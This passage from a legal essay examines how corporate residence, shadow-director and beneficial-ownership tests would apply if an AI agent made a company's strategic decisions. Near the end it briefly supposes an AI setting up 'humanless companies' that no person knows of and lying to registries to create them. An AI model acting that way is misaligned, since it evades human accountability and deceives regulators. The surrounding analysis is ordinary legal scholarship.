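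The Court of Appeal restored the original result. All three judges agreed that the Upper Tribunal had misread the First-tier Tribunal's decision as accusing the directors of breaching their duties, when it had found as a fact that they acted on what they took to be an instruction. Lord Justice Newey, who gave the main judgment, went little further. The companies had not asked the court to uphold the Upper Tribunal's result on any other ground, so the appeal depended on the Upper Tribunal's reasons.

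Lord Justice Nugee accepted the outcome but had "very considerable reservations" about the original ruling. The companies' barrister had argued that no earlier court had held that a board lacked control when it had met, understood the proposal and the reasons for it, reviewed the documents and satisfied itself that the deal was lawful. Nugee thought he was right. He would ask only "did they make the decision?", regardless of how much thought the directors gave a proposal or why they agreed to it. In his view, the parent's instruction explained why the directors had decided to buy, but it didn't show that they had decided nothing. He agreed that the parent had made the strategic decision, but thought the boards had also made decisions of their own.

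Lord Justice David Richards did not share these concerns. Once the tribunal had found that the directors believed they were under orders, he thought it inevitably followed that the parent had made the decision. Directors have to check that an order is lawful because they would also be liable for obeying an unlawful one, but he didn't think these checks affected who had decided on the deal. Newey declined to take a side because the court had not heard full argument on Nugee's points.

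The two judges used "decide" in different senses. Nugee counted choosing to comply as deciding, which even a soldier under orders can do. David Richards looked at who chose what the company would do, which is much more useful for identifying its effective manager. The law firm Collyer Bristow (2021) complained that the judgment left "unhelpful ambiguity", and Carey Olsen's *Tax residency, corporate governance and directors' decision-making* also says it is uncertain how engaged directors need to be.

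### Eighteen years of referring upwards

The most recent of the four cases, *Cogefin*, concerned a Bermuda company founded in 1996 to hold investments for a family trust. Its directors were lawyers in Bermuda. Giuseppe Ciardi, a beneficiary of the trust, was an investment banker who lived in Britain. The First-tier Tribunal gave its decision on 30 July 2026, according to *FTT Releases Decision on Corporate Residence* by Devereux Chambers, whose barristers represented the tax authority. The tribunal held that Cogefin was resident in Britain from 1999 to 2017 because its directors had abdicated their decisions to Ciardi, from hedge fund investments worth millions of pounds to the payment of property taxes.

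The correspondence suggested that the directors did not consider Ciardi's recommendations independently, although the company argued that they did and that he was an investment adviser. Solicitor News' *Bermuda Company ruled UK tax resident after tribunal examines two decades of decisions* gives the example of a £2 million investment in shares of Lavendon Group, which Ciardi negotiated directly with the bank Morgan Stanley before anyone asked the directors for the paperwork to authorise it. The company's administrators also sought his approval for bills and investment payments, even where Cogefin had a binding obligation to pay, according to S&W's *Location, location, location*. This treated him as the boss, because directors who wanted advice might ask an expert whether an investment is sensible, but they would not need his permission to pay a bill the company already owed.

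The tribunal read more than 20,000 pages of records and trusted them over the witnesses' memories. It thought the directors were honest, but S&W explain that the directors' testimony reflected assumptions about what should have happened. The directors had signed accounts without reviewing them, and they saw themselves as something like trustees, carrying out the wishes of the trust's beneficial owner. According to S&W, the tribunal also accepted that Ciardi was a shadow or de facto director, categories that have their own tests in company law.

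This can happen without anyone intending it. The tribunal found that the directors sincerely believed Cogefin was not resident in Britain, so it treated their failure to notify the tax authority as careless and reduced the penalties to 25% of the tax at stake. It also cancelled a notice that would have made Ciardi personally liable. Neither Devereux Chambers nor Solicitor News mentions an appeal. A First-tier decision doesn't bind later tribunals, so *Cogefin* doesn't resolve the disagreement between Nugee and David Richards.

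### A working rule, tried on three directors

Directors make a decision if they know what they are approving, are free to refuse it, and approve it because they have concluded that the company should do it. They don't need to have thought of the idea, investigated it well or been right. They haven't made the decision if they don't know what they are signing, or if they comply only because someone told them to. Nugee would not require directors to reach their own conclusion about the merits.

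Suppose the importer's overseas owner emails a proposal to close the warehouse. A director spends twenty minutes reading it, finds it convincing and signs, without asking questions or commissioning a second set of figures. She has still made a decision. ABN AMRO did no more than this for the July purchase, and perhaps less. Even the First-tier Tribunal in *Development Securities* accepted that a board can do exactly what its parent planned, as long as it properly considers the proposal.

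A director who signs a proposal without reading it or otherwise knowing what it contains has not decided. Park accepted in *Wood v Holden* that directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are" would hardly be in control. It is harder to prove that a director didn't decide, because her signature looks the same whether or not she did, and a court might infer a decision from it, as Chadwick did. She may also have left the document unread because the owner had fully explained it by telephone, in which case she knew what she was signing and not having read it proves very little.

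The hardest version is a director who would have refused an unlawful closure, but who signs once a lawyer tells her the closure would be legal, without considering anything else. David Richards would probably say that the owner made this decision, and Nugee that the director did. An older case, *Untelrab* (1996), suggests a middle position. In a passage that Hughes quotes, a board that uses its discretion keeps control if it "would have refused to carry out an improper or unwise transaction". This director would refuse an improper closure but not an unwise one. The outcome probably depends on how she understood the email. If she took it as an order, a tribunal could find that the owner had decided, and a higher court would be reluctant to overturn that finding. If she took it as a recommendation that she had no reason to reject, *Wood v Holden* supports treating the decision as hers.

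### When an AI has all the ideas

Suppose the proposals come from an AI agent. It drafts every strategy paper the importer's board sees, including which warehouse to close, which bank to borrow from and whom to appoint as chief executive. The directors read each paper, understand it, find it persuasive and sign. After two years they have never proposed anything themselves or turned anything down. Under the working rule, they have managed the company throughout. In *Wood v Holden*, other people devised the plan, drafted the agreement, set the price and expected ABN AMRO to accept, but ABN AMRO still made the decision. Constant agreement may be a reason to measure how carefully the directors review proposals, but it doesn't show that they have stopped deciding.

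The board weakens its position if it only checks the AI's work for mistakes, as people who review AI output often do when they confirm that the figures add up and that a lawyer is content. The Jersey directors found a mismatch in a notice period, and Trapman noticed differences between two letters. Catching an error shows that somebody read the document, but not that anybody considered whether the company should go ahead. The pattern in *Cogefin* would be even worse. If the importer's staff ask the agent whether they may pay a supplier, and get a director's signature afterwards, they are treating the agent as the person in charge.

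There are good reasons for setting the standard this low. Park pointed out that parent companies normally make plans for their subsidiaries and the subsidiaries' directors normally follow them. If that were enough to move a subsidiary's residence, countries would constantly clash over who could tax the same profits. Directors also have to rely on people who know more than they do, and a board that follows a good engineer's advice about a boiler is doing its job. A stricter test would require judges to grade how well directors think. It might even help careless directors, who could answer a negligence claim by arguing that they had thought too little to have made a decision at all. Treating bad decisions as decisions keeps the people who signed responsible, which is especially valuable when the proposal came from an AI, because nobody can sue an AI.

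Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that *Wood v Holden* was wrongly decided, and she warns tax advisers not to treat its facts as a guide to how much influence from Britain is safe. In *Bywater*, four of the Australian judges said that courts should not follow *Wood v Holden* if it means a board can keep control while carrying out outside directions without actively considering the company's interests. A low standard is also easy to meet on purpose, because professional directors can learn to read the board paper, ask a question about stamp duty and have someone minute the discussion.

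An AI that writes the directors' proposals creates a further difficulty, because it also chooses which alternatives to include. A paper that recommends closing the northern warehouse may compare it with closing the southern one and never mention subletting half of each. The directors can refuse the closure, but they can't choose an option they have never heard of. Nugee accepted that the parent in *Development Securities* had made the strategic decision, but he still thought the subsidiaries' boards had made their own decisions. Under his reasoning, an AI agent in the parent's place could set a company's strategy while the directors remained, in law, the people who manage it. That result is sensible for a court deciding whom to hold responsible, since the directors could have refused, but it gives very little help to an investigator trying to find out where the company's strategy comes from.

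## Whether the residence test can identify an AI as the manager

None of the judges in the residence cases had to consider software. The argument for applying their method to it is short:

1. Who effectively manages a company is a question of fact.
2. Courts answer it by examining who originated, considered and settled the company's strategic decisions.
3. An investigator can establish those facts whether or not the decider is a legal person.
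4. The same inquiry can therefore show that an AI, and not the board, makes the company's decisions.

The argument mostly works, but it needs a correction about what courts examine, and it gives a tax authority less than it would want.

### A question of fact, with a head start for the directors

Lord Loreburn called residence a pure question of fact in *De Beers*, and courts elsewhere have followed him. *Residence for corporate income tax purposes* (Pinto Nogueira, 2025) compares reports from specialists in many countries and finds that every test based on management gives priority to whoever makes the decisions in practice over whoever has formal authority to make them.

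Investigators start with a view about who should manage a company. According to HMRC's *INTM120180*, a review of residence normally begins with where and by whom the company ought to be managed under its constitution and the law of its home country. Canadian courts want "cogent evidence" before they accept that anyone but the directors is in charge. Pinto Nogueira wants legislatures to write a high threshold into law, because he worries that courts will otherwise drift into a psychological study of who dominates whom. Anyone alleging that an AI runs a company would therefore start at a disadvantage, but only in how much evidence they need.

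A court has to decide what "management" means, which is a question of law, before it can look for the facts. Nugee and David Richards had the same findings about the Jersey boards but disagreed about whether those boards had decided anything. Countries also disagree about which level of management counts. Pinto Nogueira reports that courts and officials in Germany, Austria, Switzerland, Denmark and Finland tend to look at daily management. Since a 2023 reform, Italy has treated a company as resident if either its strategic or its daily management is there for most of the year.

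An AI agent that sets prices, orders stock and draws up the rota would therefore qualify as a company's manager much more easily under the German approach than under the British one. Luna ran the daily business of Andon Market but didn't choose its city, lease or goal, so it would come far closer to qualifying under the German approach. The British approach is the better guide to whether an AI is running a company as a whole.

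### Settling a decision matters more than originating it

The three things that courts examine are not equally important, although the argument lists them as if they were. In *Wood v Holden*, Price Waterhouse originated everything, but the Dutch director still made the decision. Similarly, in Pinto Nogueira's view, an outside firm that sells management guidance isn't the manager if its guidance helps the board to decide, even when the board almost always follows it. An investigator also has to ask whether the board was able to decide for itself.

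Whoever settles a decision is the manager. Who thought of it and who considered it are only evidence of who settled it. A decision is settled once nobody is realistically going to change it. Suppose the furniture importer's agent picks the northern warehouse for closure on Monday, and the directors sign the resolution on Friday without knowing which warehouse it names. The agent settled the matter on Monday. If the directors instead read the proposal and would have refused a bad one, they settled it on Friday. The directors didn't make the choice if they would have signed just as readily, without noticing any difference, had the agent picked the southern warehouse.

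This correction narrows the argument to companies whose directors don't reach their own conclusions about the AI's proposals.

### Whether the decider has to be a person

The agent can choose a warehouse without being able to own property or appear in court. An investigator can find out when the agent gave notice to the landlord, who saw the notice first and what the directors knew, much as the Australian judges found out what Vanda Gould had done from his office in Sydney.

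A court doesn't need a theory of machine minds to establish that the company carried out an AI agent's choice. The law does offer some support for the objection that software has no mind and so can't decide anything. Pinto Nogueira quotes Viscount Haldane, who wrote in 1915 that a company has no mind of its own and that its "directing mind and will" must therefore belong to somebody else. A program without a will could never fill that role. But Pinto Nogueira also points out that courts can't observe what happens inside a decision-maker's head, so they work from outward signs such as emails, memos, recorded conversations and what the company went on to do. An AI agent can leave all of these behind. A court does still need to know what the directors understood, because that shows whether the board decided.

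The legal effect of such a finding is less clear. HMRC tells its staff that control may lie with the board or with "some other person", and gives a parent company and an individual shareholder as examples. Pinto Nogueira also describes the usurper as another governing body or another person, meaning an individual or a company. An official who read these words literally could accept that an AI agent had made every decision and still conclude that it can't hold central management and control. But HMRC and Pinto Nogueira were describing existing cases, none of which required a choice between a person and a program.

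The conclusion therefore holds as a claim about what an inquiry can establish, but it requires two findings. The first, that the directors only signed, shows that the board wasn't in charge but not who was. It might have been an operations manager who rewrote the agent's instructions every Monday, or who kept prompting it until it gave the answer she wanted, as Andon Labs' staff may have done over the dismissed clerk. The investigator therefore also needs evidence that the agent made the decisions and that nobody was making them through it.

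### Every usurper so far had people behind it

In all the decided cases, the outsider who took over a company was a human being or another company. These cases do not establish that only a human being or a company can take over, because nobody had asked the courts for a complete list of who could. The tax inspector in *Unit Construction* relied on the limits of earlier cases in a similar way, and lost.

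Still, treating an AI as the manager would be a bigger step than treating a parent company as one. The parent, Alfred Booth & Co, acted through directors who met in London, so the Lords could trace control back to people. A judge faced with an AI agent would probably also trace control back to a person, most obviously whoever gave the agent its goals.

### The AI as a tool

An AI agent could be seen as a very elaborate spreadsheet, and a spreadsheet does not manage a company just because the directors rely on its totals. In a 1957 judgment that Pinto Nogueira quotes, Lord Justice Denning contrasted the directors, who represent a company's mind, with employees who are "nothing more than hands". On this view, the person who sets the agent's goals is the mind and the agent is the hands.

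Whether this is right depends on how much the goal leaves the agent to decide. If the importer's founder tells the agent to close the northern warehouse if it stays less than half full for three months, and the agent later closes it, the founder made that decision in advance and the agent only checked the stock. But if the founder tells the agent to make the business as profitable as possible, that doesn't settle whether to close a warehouse, take out a loan or start selling kitchens. Shareholders give boards much the same goal, and nobody calls the shareholders managers because of it.

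The founder could also rewrite the goal or switch the agent off. But shareholders can usually dismiss directors without being managers themselves, because courts look for control that someone exercises. The tool objection therefore succeeds if a person's instructions settle the strategic decisions, or if the person keeps adjusting the instructions until the agent gives the answer they want, but it fails if the instructions are broad and nobody intervenes in the agent's later decisions.

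Some definitions of autonomous AI require much more independence than this. *Spiritus Ex Machina* (Carvalho, 2019) defines it as a system that can perform tasks associated with human intelligence and beyond, that no human controls directly or indirectly, and that has full managerial power over its own actions and resources. Such a system clearly wouldn't be a tool, but the definition is far too strict for identifying an effective manager, since a human chief executive whom the board can sack wouldn't meet it either.

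### A board that delegates on purpose

Suppose the importer's board resolves in January to give the agent authority over strategy for a year. The company's lawyers would probably prefer a different defence, arguing that every later decision is really the directors' because they knew what they were doing when they passed the resolution.

The directors did make one strategic decision, to delegate the others. They didn't decide in January to close a warehouse in June, because nobody had suggested it yet. Pinto Nogueira explains that if a board passes its powers to a committee, formally or informally, and then merely ratifies what the committee does, the company's place of management is wherever the committee makes its decisions. It would be strange if the same resolution moved management to a committee but left it with the board when the delegate was a program. The agent wouldn't have usurped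 the board's powers, since the board gave them to it, but it would still be the effective manager.

The lawyers have a better case if the board keeps supervising the agent, as the company in the Koitaki case supervised its plantation manager. The board probably keeps control if it sets the agent's budget, studies its results each month and has overruled it on something important, but it doesn't keep control if it passed the January resolution and then stopped meeting. In that case the directors would still have to answer for the closure, but that doesn't mean they made the decision.

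### A manager with no address

Both residence tests are meant to identify a country, which may not be possible when the manager is an AI agent. Gould worked in Sydney, but an agent's computation can move between data centres in several countries during one task. *Taxation of Autonomous AI* (2025) contrasts such systems with robots, which stand in one place and so fit the traditional rules on where to tax income.

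This is the most serious objection, but it does not affect the argument's conclusion. Handwriting can prove that a particular person wrote a letter even if nobody knows where she was when she wrote it. However, a judge who can see that naming the agent as the manager would not give the company a country of residence has a strong incentive to name a human instead.

*AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* (Collier and van Elzelingen, 2026) traces this difficulty to an assumption in the rules for dividing a multinational's income between countries. Those rules put great weight on where certain decisions are made. They don't expressly require a natural person to make the decisions, but they assume that officials can identify the decision-makers and locate their activities in a particular country. The paper argues that AI exposes how much the existing tests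 depend on this assumption.

The residence test requires identifying the agent behind a decision and placing it in a country. A company's records might identify the agent beyond any doubt but give no reason to choose one country over another. Identification can also fail if the company runs many agents at once or changes the underlying model without recording when.

*Place of Effective Management in the Digital Economy*, a 2020 article in the journal *Intertax*, raised a related worry before AI agents were in common use. The test of effective management rests on what the article calls an "axiom of one location" for the major decisions. Companies that rely on algorithms and large amounts of data tend to replace a hierarchy with decisions spread across the organisation. In such a company, a major decision may emerge from thousands of small ones without anyone, human or AI, making it at a particular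 moment, just as the shop in an earlier example became a discounter through many separate price changes.

Residence tests can point to several countries when a company's human managers are spread across them. *Residence of Legal Entities for Corporate Income Taxation* (Muscat, 2025) describes a case study that tax specialists discussed at a congress in Lisbon. The company in the example, Videoadd, was incorporated in the United States and had a board of British residents, a headquarters in India, executives living in four countries, technical staff in Bolivia and a sales team in Australia. The national reports suggested that eight countries could plausibly claim it as a resident. If a single AI agent manages a company, the tests may have no location to use.

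### Control over risk

Collier and van Elzelingen discuss transfer pricing, the rules on what companies in the same group charge each other. Without these rules, a group could set its internal prices so that its profit appears wherever tax is lowest. The rules require the prices that independent companies would have agreed. Those prices depend on who bears the risks of the business, since whoever would suffer the loss is normally entitled to the gain.

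*The Functional Fallacy* (Collier and Dykes, 2025) explains how the OECD's guidelines deal with risk. Officials start with the contract, which says which company bears a given risk. They then check whether that company controls the risk, which chiefly means deciding whether to take it on and how to manage it. The company also needs enough money to absorb the loss. If it lacks either, officials reconstruct the transaction for tax purposes to fit what the companies did.

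Suppose a Singapore company in the importer's group owns all the stock under a contract and bears the loss on any sofas that don't sell. If buyers at a sister company in Hamburg decide how many sofas to order and when to discount them, the German tax authority can argue that the Hamburg company controls the risk and should have the profit. Now suppose an AI agent replaces the buyers and serves the whole group. Officials could decide that the people who chose the agent and set its spending limits control the risk, if those people made real decisions about it. Otherwise they might find that nobody in the group controls the risk, and they would have only the contract to help them decide which company should have the profit.

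This test is harder to apply to an AI than the residence test. Collier and Dykes describe it as a search for *human* activity. Courts have used similar language when dividing profits between a company and its foreign branch. According to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), Sweden's Supreme Court held that the division depends particularly on where the personnel with authority to manage risk and make decisions are located. Courts deciding residence have asked the broader question of who controls the company in fact, and in *Unit Construction* they recognized a controller that the companies' own rules didn't allow.

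Collier and Dykes also doubt that officials can always work out companies' rights and obligations from their conduct, and this doubt applies more strongly to an AI. A record that the agent ordered 4,000 sofas is good evidence of who chose the number, but very little evidence of which company had agreed to bear the loss.

### Where an AI-managed importer might be resident

Suppose the importer is a single company, registered in Jersey, where two directors sign whatever the agent drafts without reading it. The warehouses and customers are in Britain. The owner lives in Singapore and never intervenes. A contractor in Sydney set up the agent and wrote its instructions, and the model runs on servers in Virginia.

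| Candidate | Country | Reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The servers | United States | The computation happens there | The cloud provider can move it without telling anyone |
| The person who configured the agent | Australia | Its instructions came from a person in a known place | She may have installed it and left |
| The owner | Singapore | The owner could replace the agent and the directors | The owner doesn't use that power |
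| The place of business | Britain | The stock, the customers and the effects of the decisions are there | Management tests usually leave this out |
| The place of registration | Jersey | It always gives an answer | Founders can choose it for a fee |
| None | None | It avoids pretending that the agent is somewhere | No country taxes the company as a resident |

The servers are the weakest candidate. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), an Australian law firm, says Australia's tax office did not normally treat a server alone as a foreign company's permanent establishment, which is a taxable presence such as a branch. The firm warns that the office may now argue otherwise if a foreign company keeps significant control over what a data centre does, which can include making decisions with AI. Even then, Australia would tax only the profits of that presence, whereas residence can expose a company's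 worldwide profits to tax. European value added tax rules lead to a similar result. VATupdate, summarising an article on "zero-person companies", reports that cloud infrastructure and autonomous agents alone are unlikely to amount to a fixed establishment, and that the rules depend on finding a "human anchor", such as a director or founder.

A server rule would also assign many companies to a country that wouldn't tax them as residents. *AI and tax* (Geale and Varrasso, 2026) puts the American share of data-centre infrastructure at 45% to 54%. But the United States decides residence by registration, so it wouldn't treat a Jersey company as resident even if the company's agent ran in Virginia.

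Geale and Varrasso, who advise on Australian tax, expect boards and executives to move some strategic decisions to AI. They say that a foreign company "could be argued" to have its central management and control in Australia as a result, which would make it resident if it also carries on business there. They don't explain what would place the AI in Australia. Since they advise companies to check whether decisions made through AI are happening there in substance, they may be thinking of executives in Australia who use it. In that case, control would be located in Australia because the executives are there, and quite possibly they, rather than the AI, would be exercising it.

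The same reasoning applies to the contractor, who may be the real manager if she writes the importer's strategy into the agent's instructions and keeps revising it. HMRC's *INTM120170* explains that the company's residence depends on where an individual exercises control, so her own tax residence would be irrelevant. If she only installed the agent, she is not the manager, just as a recruiter who once found the company a chief executive would not be.

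The owner's claim depends on a power nobody has used, which is a poor basis for a test of who actually manages the company. Rules on beneficial ownership would identify the owner, but they serve a different purpose.

Carvalho proposes taxing autonomous AI as if it were an individual. In Wolters Kluwer's *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, he discusses where such an AI should be resident with Xavier Oberson, a professor in Geneva. Carvalho would look first for a place of business, and make the AI resident wherever it has a clear physical marker of its economic activity. His example is an AI that runs a single automated factory making robotic bees. Oberson objects that using servers, factories or places of registration would create difficult problems of location and soon be out of date, because AI is so mobile. Carvalho concedes much of this but doubts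 that the country with the bee factory would ever give up its claim.

The importer is an easier case, because the taxpayer is an ordinary company and its warehouses don't move. But courts and officials who apply management tests usually don't count the place where decisions take effect. Mexico is an exception because its definition, as Pinto Nogueira notes, covers the place where people "make or execute" decisions.

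For an AI with no physical marker, Carvalho proposes a "single virtual jurisdiction". Countries would tax the income that arises within their borders and agree on a common approach to the virtual jurisdiction's residents. This proposal best suits an agent that has no location, but nearly every country would need to cooperate.

That leaves registration, which some countries already use to fill gaps. Luxembourg law presumes that a company's central administration is at its registered office unless someone proves otherwise. Belgium adopted a similar presumption in 2009 to prevent avoidance through companies that were resident nowhere. A British court hearing the importer's case today would probably look first for a person who managed the company. If the evidence showed that the contractor set strategy, the court might well choose Australia. Otherwise, it would have very little basis for a decision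 under the management test, and the company's registration in Jersey would be the only remaining link that didn't depend on somebody having managed it.

No tax authority or court appears to have chosen between these candidates. Web searches as of December 2026 found no ruling or official guidance on where a company is resident if an AI makes its highest-level decisions. Practitioners and academics have mostly written about related problems. One May 2026 issue of Tax Notes International included two articles on AI and permanent establishments, one of them by Carvalho. Mayer Brown's *Companies Sharing of AI Agents Risks More Tax Fights* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether affiliates that share an agent are buying a service or using intellectual property. Anthony Pastore, a partner at the firm, suggests drawing on US cloud computing regulations until more specific guidance is issued.

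### Detecting control and assigning its consequences

A court could find that an agent makes all of the importer's strategic decisions and still treat the company as resident in Jersey. These findings are consistent because who decides is a fact about the company and residence is a legal consequence. A court could likewise find that the agent chose to close the warehouse, but hold the two directors responsible and order them to compensate the company for allowing the closure.

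People make mistakes when they infer who manages a company from who is legally liable or where the company is resident. Directors who are liable for a decision may never have heard of it, and a company that is resident in Jersey by default may have nobody there who could explain its business.

Auditors and company regulators are better placed than tax courts to identify an AI as the manager, because they can ask who manages a company without having to decide which country it is managed from. Like the courts in the residence cases, they can read a company's correspondence to find out who was making its decisions. If they find that an AI agent was making them, they can report that wherever the agent's servers are.

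## Other legal tests for hidden control

Tax officials, courts and banks all have to look behind a company's official titles. Company law lets a court treat an outsider as a director, and banks must identify the human behind each corporate customer. European data protection law also restricts the decisions that machines make about people. Each of these rules would cover part of what happens in a company run by an AI.

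### Shadow directors

A shadow director is a person who is not a director but whose directions the directors are accustomed to follow. Without this category, someone could escape a director's duties by running a company through nominal directors. The British definition, in the part of the Companies Act 2006 headed *A company's directors*, covers "a person in accordance with whose directions or instructions the directors" are accustomed to act.

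The definition of a shadow director uses the word "accustomed", so one obeyed instruction is not enough. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), Mr Justice Hart required a habit shared by all the directors, "or at least a consistent majority of them". If only two of five directors habitually follow a person's instructions, that person is not a shadow director.

The leading authority is the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another* (2000). Lord Justice Morritt explained that the purpose of the rule is to identify people "with real influence in the corporate affairs of the company", apart from its professional advisers. The influence need not extend to everything the company does. A court can usually find that a message was a direction from its content and what the board then did, without proof of what either side understood by it. Advice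 can count too, because it guides the recipient just as instructions do. The directors need not have surrendered their discretion, and can be accustomed to act on someone's directions even if they think carefully each time.

That makes the test wider than the residence test. An outsider whose proposals the board always considers and accepts has only influenced the board under *Wood v Holden*, but could be a shadow director under *Deverill*. The furniture importer's directors, who considered and approved an AI agent's strategy papers for two years, kept control for tax purposes, but they were also accustomed to act on the agent's guidance. Even if a court could legally call software a shadow director, the finding would prove only that the agent influenced the board, which might still have been making the decisions.

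Lawyers differ on how easily someone becomes a shadow director. Witney argues in a paper on shadow directors' duties that it is quite hard, since an outsider does not become one just because directors seek their advice. Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court guidance on de facto directors* (2014) notes that courts have several times found someone to be a shadow director, and that the test for de facto directors looks harder to meet.

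The Act's definition of a shadow director excludes advice given in a professional capacity, so a solicitor does not become one just because the board always follows their advice. A parent company does not owe a subsidiary the general duties of a director merely because the subsidiary's board follows its instructions. Under today's wording, a parent that took over the running of its subsidiaries, as Alfred Booth & Co did in *Unit Construction*, could have their central management and control without owing them those duties as a shadow director.

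The bigger obstacle to treating an AI as a shadow director is the word "person". Shadow directors may be individuals or companies, according to HMRC's *Entitlement to National Minimum Wage*, but software is neither. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, concluded in a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that an AI can't be a shadow director under Australian law because no statute has made it a legal person. But he also asked why an AI with a shadow director's influence should escape the standards that apply to directors, and how anyone would hold it to them.

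A company could get around the obstacle by putting the AI inside a separate legal entity. GUBERNA's *The (partial) replacement of human directors by AI-systems* describes a Belgian study which found that an AI can't replace human directors in Belgium, but that in theory the owners could put it inside a limited company and appoint that company to the board. A court could then name the new company in its judgment. But the new company would need its own directors, and if they only signed what the AI produced, an investigator would be asking whether the AI was effectively managing that company too.

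### De facto directors

A de facto director is a person who acts as a director without having been validly appointed. The Companies Act defines a director as "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called", which is circular, as Fieldfisher's *What is a de facto director* points out. Courts once used the idea mainly for people whose appointment was defective or had run out, but they now look at conduct. *The dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, lists conduct that can count, such as being the only signatory on the bank account, negotiating on the board's behalf or appointing senior managers.

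A shadow director acts through the board, while a de facto director does the board's work directly, and one person can do both. In *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker said that both ideas involve a person's "real influence" in how a company is governed, which may be open, concealed or a mixture.

In August 2026 Mr Justice Fancourt found that a man who held no office at a property company was both its shadow director and its de facto director, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants*. The company had been set up to manage an offshore entrepreneur's interests. Its registered director testified that he managed the construction work and otherwise signed what he was given. The other man decided which creditors to pay, instructed solicitors, dealt with employment contracts and eventually put the company into liquidation. The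 company held no board meetings and documented no decisions. Fancourt assessed damages of more than £900,000 for letting it trade on while insolvent.

If an AI agent had done all of this, an investigator could have established nearly all the same facts from the company's emails and bank records, but could not have applied the legal label. The case also shows why testimony needs to be treated with caution. The judge had barred the defendants from defending themselves after they failed to disclose documents, so only the judge questioned the registered director's account. A director facing a claim has an obvious reason to say somebody else ran the company, and an AI can't contradict him.

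Irwin Mitchell's *The implications for directors' duties of the High Court's decision* (2025) explains that, after a case about two companies, Stacks and Staffs Furnishing, a director in name only can still be liable for wrongful trading, and that complete inactivity is unreasonable by definition. Directors in Australia may also be unable to deliberately hand their powers to an AI. The statute there lets them delegate to a committee, another director, an employee or "any other person", and Bell concludes that this does not include an AI. Such a limit affects who is liable for a bad decision, but it doesn't change who made it.

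### Whether the person who configured the agent qualifies

If the law requires the controller to be a person, the obvious candidate is whoever set up the agent. In the importer's case, that is the contractor in Sydney who wrote the agent's instructions. If she rewrites them each month so that the agent recommends what she wants, and the directors sign, they are accustomed to act on her directions even though they have never met her. The agent is a channel for her instructions, as an email account would be. *Deverill* supports this reading because a court looks at a communication and its consequence, not its label.

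She might answer that she was giving professional advice. An engineer's professional advice covers how to connect the agent to the accounts or stop it from sending duplicate orders. The exception for professional advice would be hard to extend to advice on which warehouse to close.

The contractor might also argue that the agent stands between her and the board. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Holland* (2010), about a man who was a director of a company that was itself the director of other companies. According to a summary by the law firm Humphreys, the majority held that this alone did not make him a de facto director of those other companies, because he and the corporate director were separate legal persons. An earlier judgment had left more room to consider the individual's conduct. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Hall & Nuttall (2006)*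 summarises it as holding that the result depends on what the individual gets the corporate director to do. The contractor's position is weaker than that of the man in *Holland* because an agent is not a legal person, so there is no separate person to whom the instructions could belong.

All of this assumes that she keeps intervening. If she only installed the agent and left, a court that called her a shadow director would be choosing her because it needed someone to hold responsible. The firm that supplies the underlying model is an even weaker candidate, since it probably doesn't know that the importer exists. Bell considers whether the provider, the company using the system or both might be liable, and whether it should matter that a company can configure a closed system for itself, but he leaves the question open.

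### The human being behind the company

A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Banks and company registries identify beneficial owners so that criminals can't hide behind a company's name. The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. *Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Knobel, 2024) quotes the FATF's definition, which covers "the natural person(s) who ultimately owns or controls a customer" and anyone on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A natural person is a human being, so the definition excludes companies and software.

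The FATF tightened its rules in 2022. Countries must now ensure that their authorities can get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about who really owns companies, according to the FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023).

Knobel's *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (2026) describes how a bank identifies a company's beneficial owner in practice. The bank first looks for anyone who holds 25% of the shares. If it finds nobody, or has doubts, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it records a senior manager. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) includes a provision that this last step does not change the definition of a beneficial owner. The bank records the manager only because it has not found a beneficial owner.

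For the importer, the bank's search ends quickly because the owner in Singapore holds all the shares. The bank records the owner and never learns about the agent. If ten investors held 10% each, the bank could not identify who controls the company from the shareholdings. It would then look for control by other means, find that no human had any, and record the managing director, who signs whatever the agent drafts. The bank's file on this nominal director would look just like the file of a company with an active one.

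Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, argues in the group's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) that AI could leave a company with no human beneficial owner to find. He distinguishes such cases from ones that only look new. Someone who uses AI to fake an identity or to register companies in bulk still controls those companies, and the problem resembles that of ordinary nominees and off-the-shelf companies. Someone who programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another also still controls it, because that person made the decisions in advance.

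The case is harder when an AI acts with substantial autonomy, in ways that even its developers can't always predict or control. A founder with no technical knowledge who only paid for such a system would have no real influence over the company's decisions, so Knobel thinks nobody could reasonably call the founder the company's beneficial owner on the basis of control.

When an AI manages an ordinary company, someone still owns the shares. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as someone who "owns or controls" the company, so an owner who controls nothing still qualifies. Knobel anticipates this point and describes it as a shortcut that the law might take. AI management alone will therefore rarely leave a company without a beneficial owner to name, and Knobel's example of the founder doesn't show otherwise.

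Knobel's argument is stronger where tracing ownership doesn't identify anyone either. Two companies can own each other, so that no person appears in the ownership chain. Today somebody usually still signs the contracts and runs the bank accounts, and an investigator can look for that person. If an AI does those jobs, there may be nobody to find. Knobel also imagines a person who asks an AI to make money, and the AI then sets up companies that the person doesn't own or know about. In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), he calls these "humanless companies" and suggests that some may already exist, but gives no example. An AI agent would currently have to lie to create one, because registering a company involves giving the name and address of a person or company.

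Knobel proposes two remedies. One is to widen the definition to include anyone who benefits from the company, as Colombia does with people who have a right to dividends. The other is to require every company to have at least one identifiable, liable human, with checks when it is formed and whenever it changes hands. Both would give creditors and prosecutors somebody to pursue, but they wouldn't help identify the manager, since a person can collect dividends for years without making any decisions.

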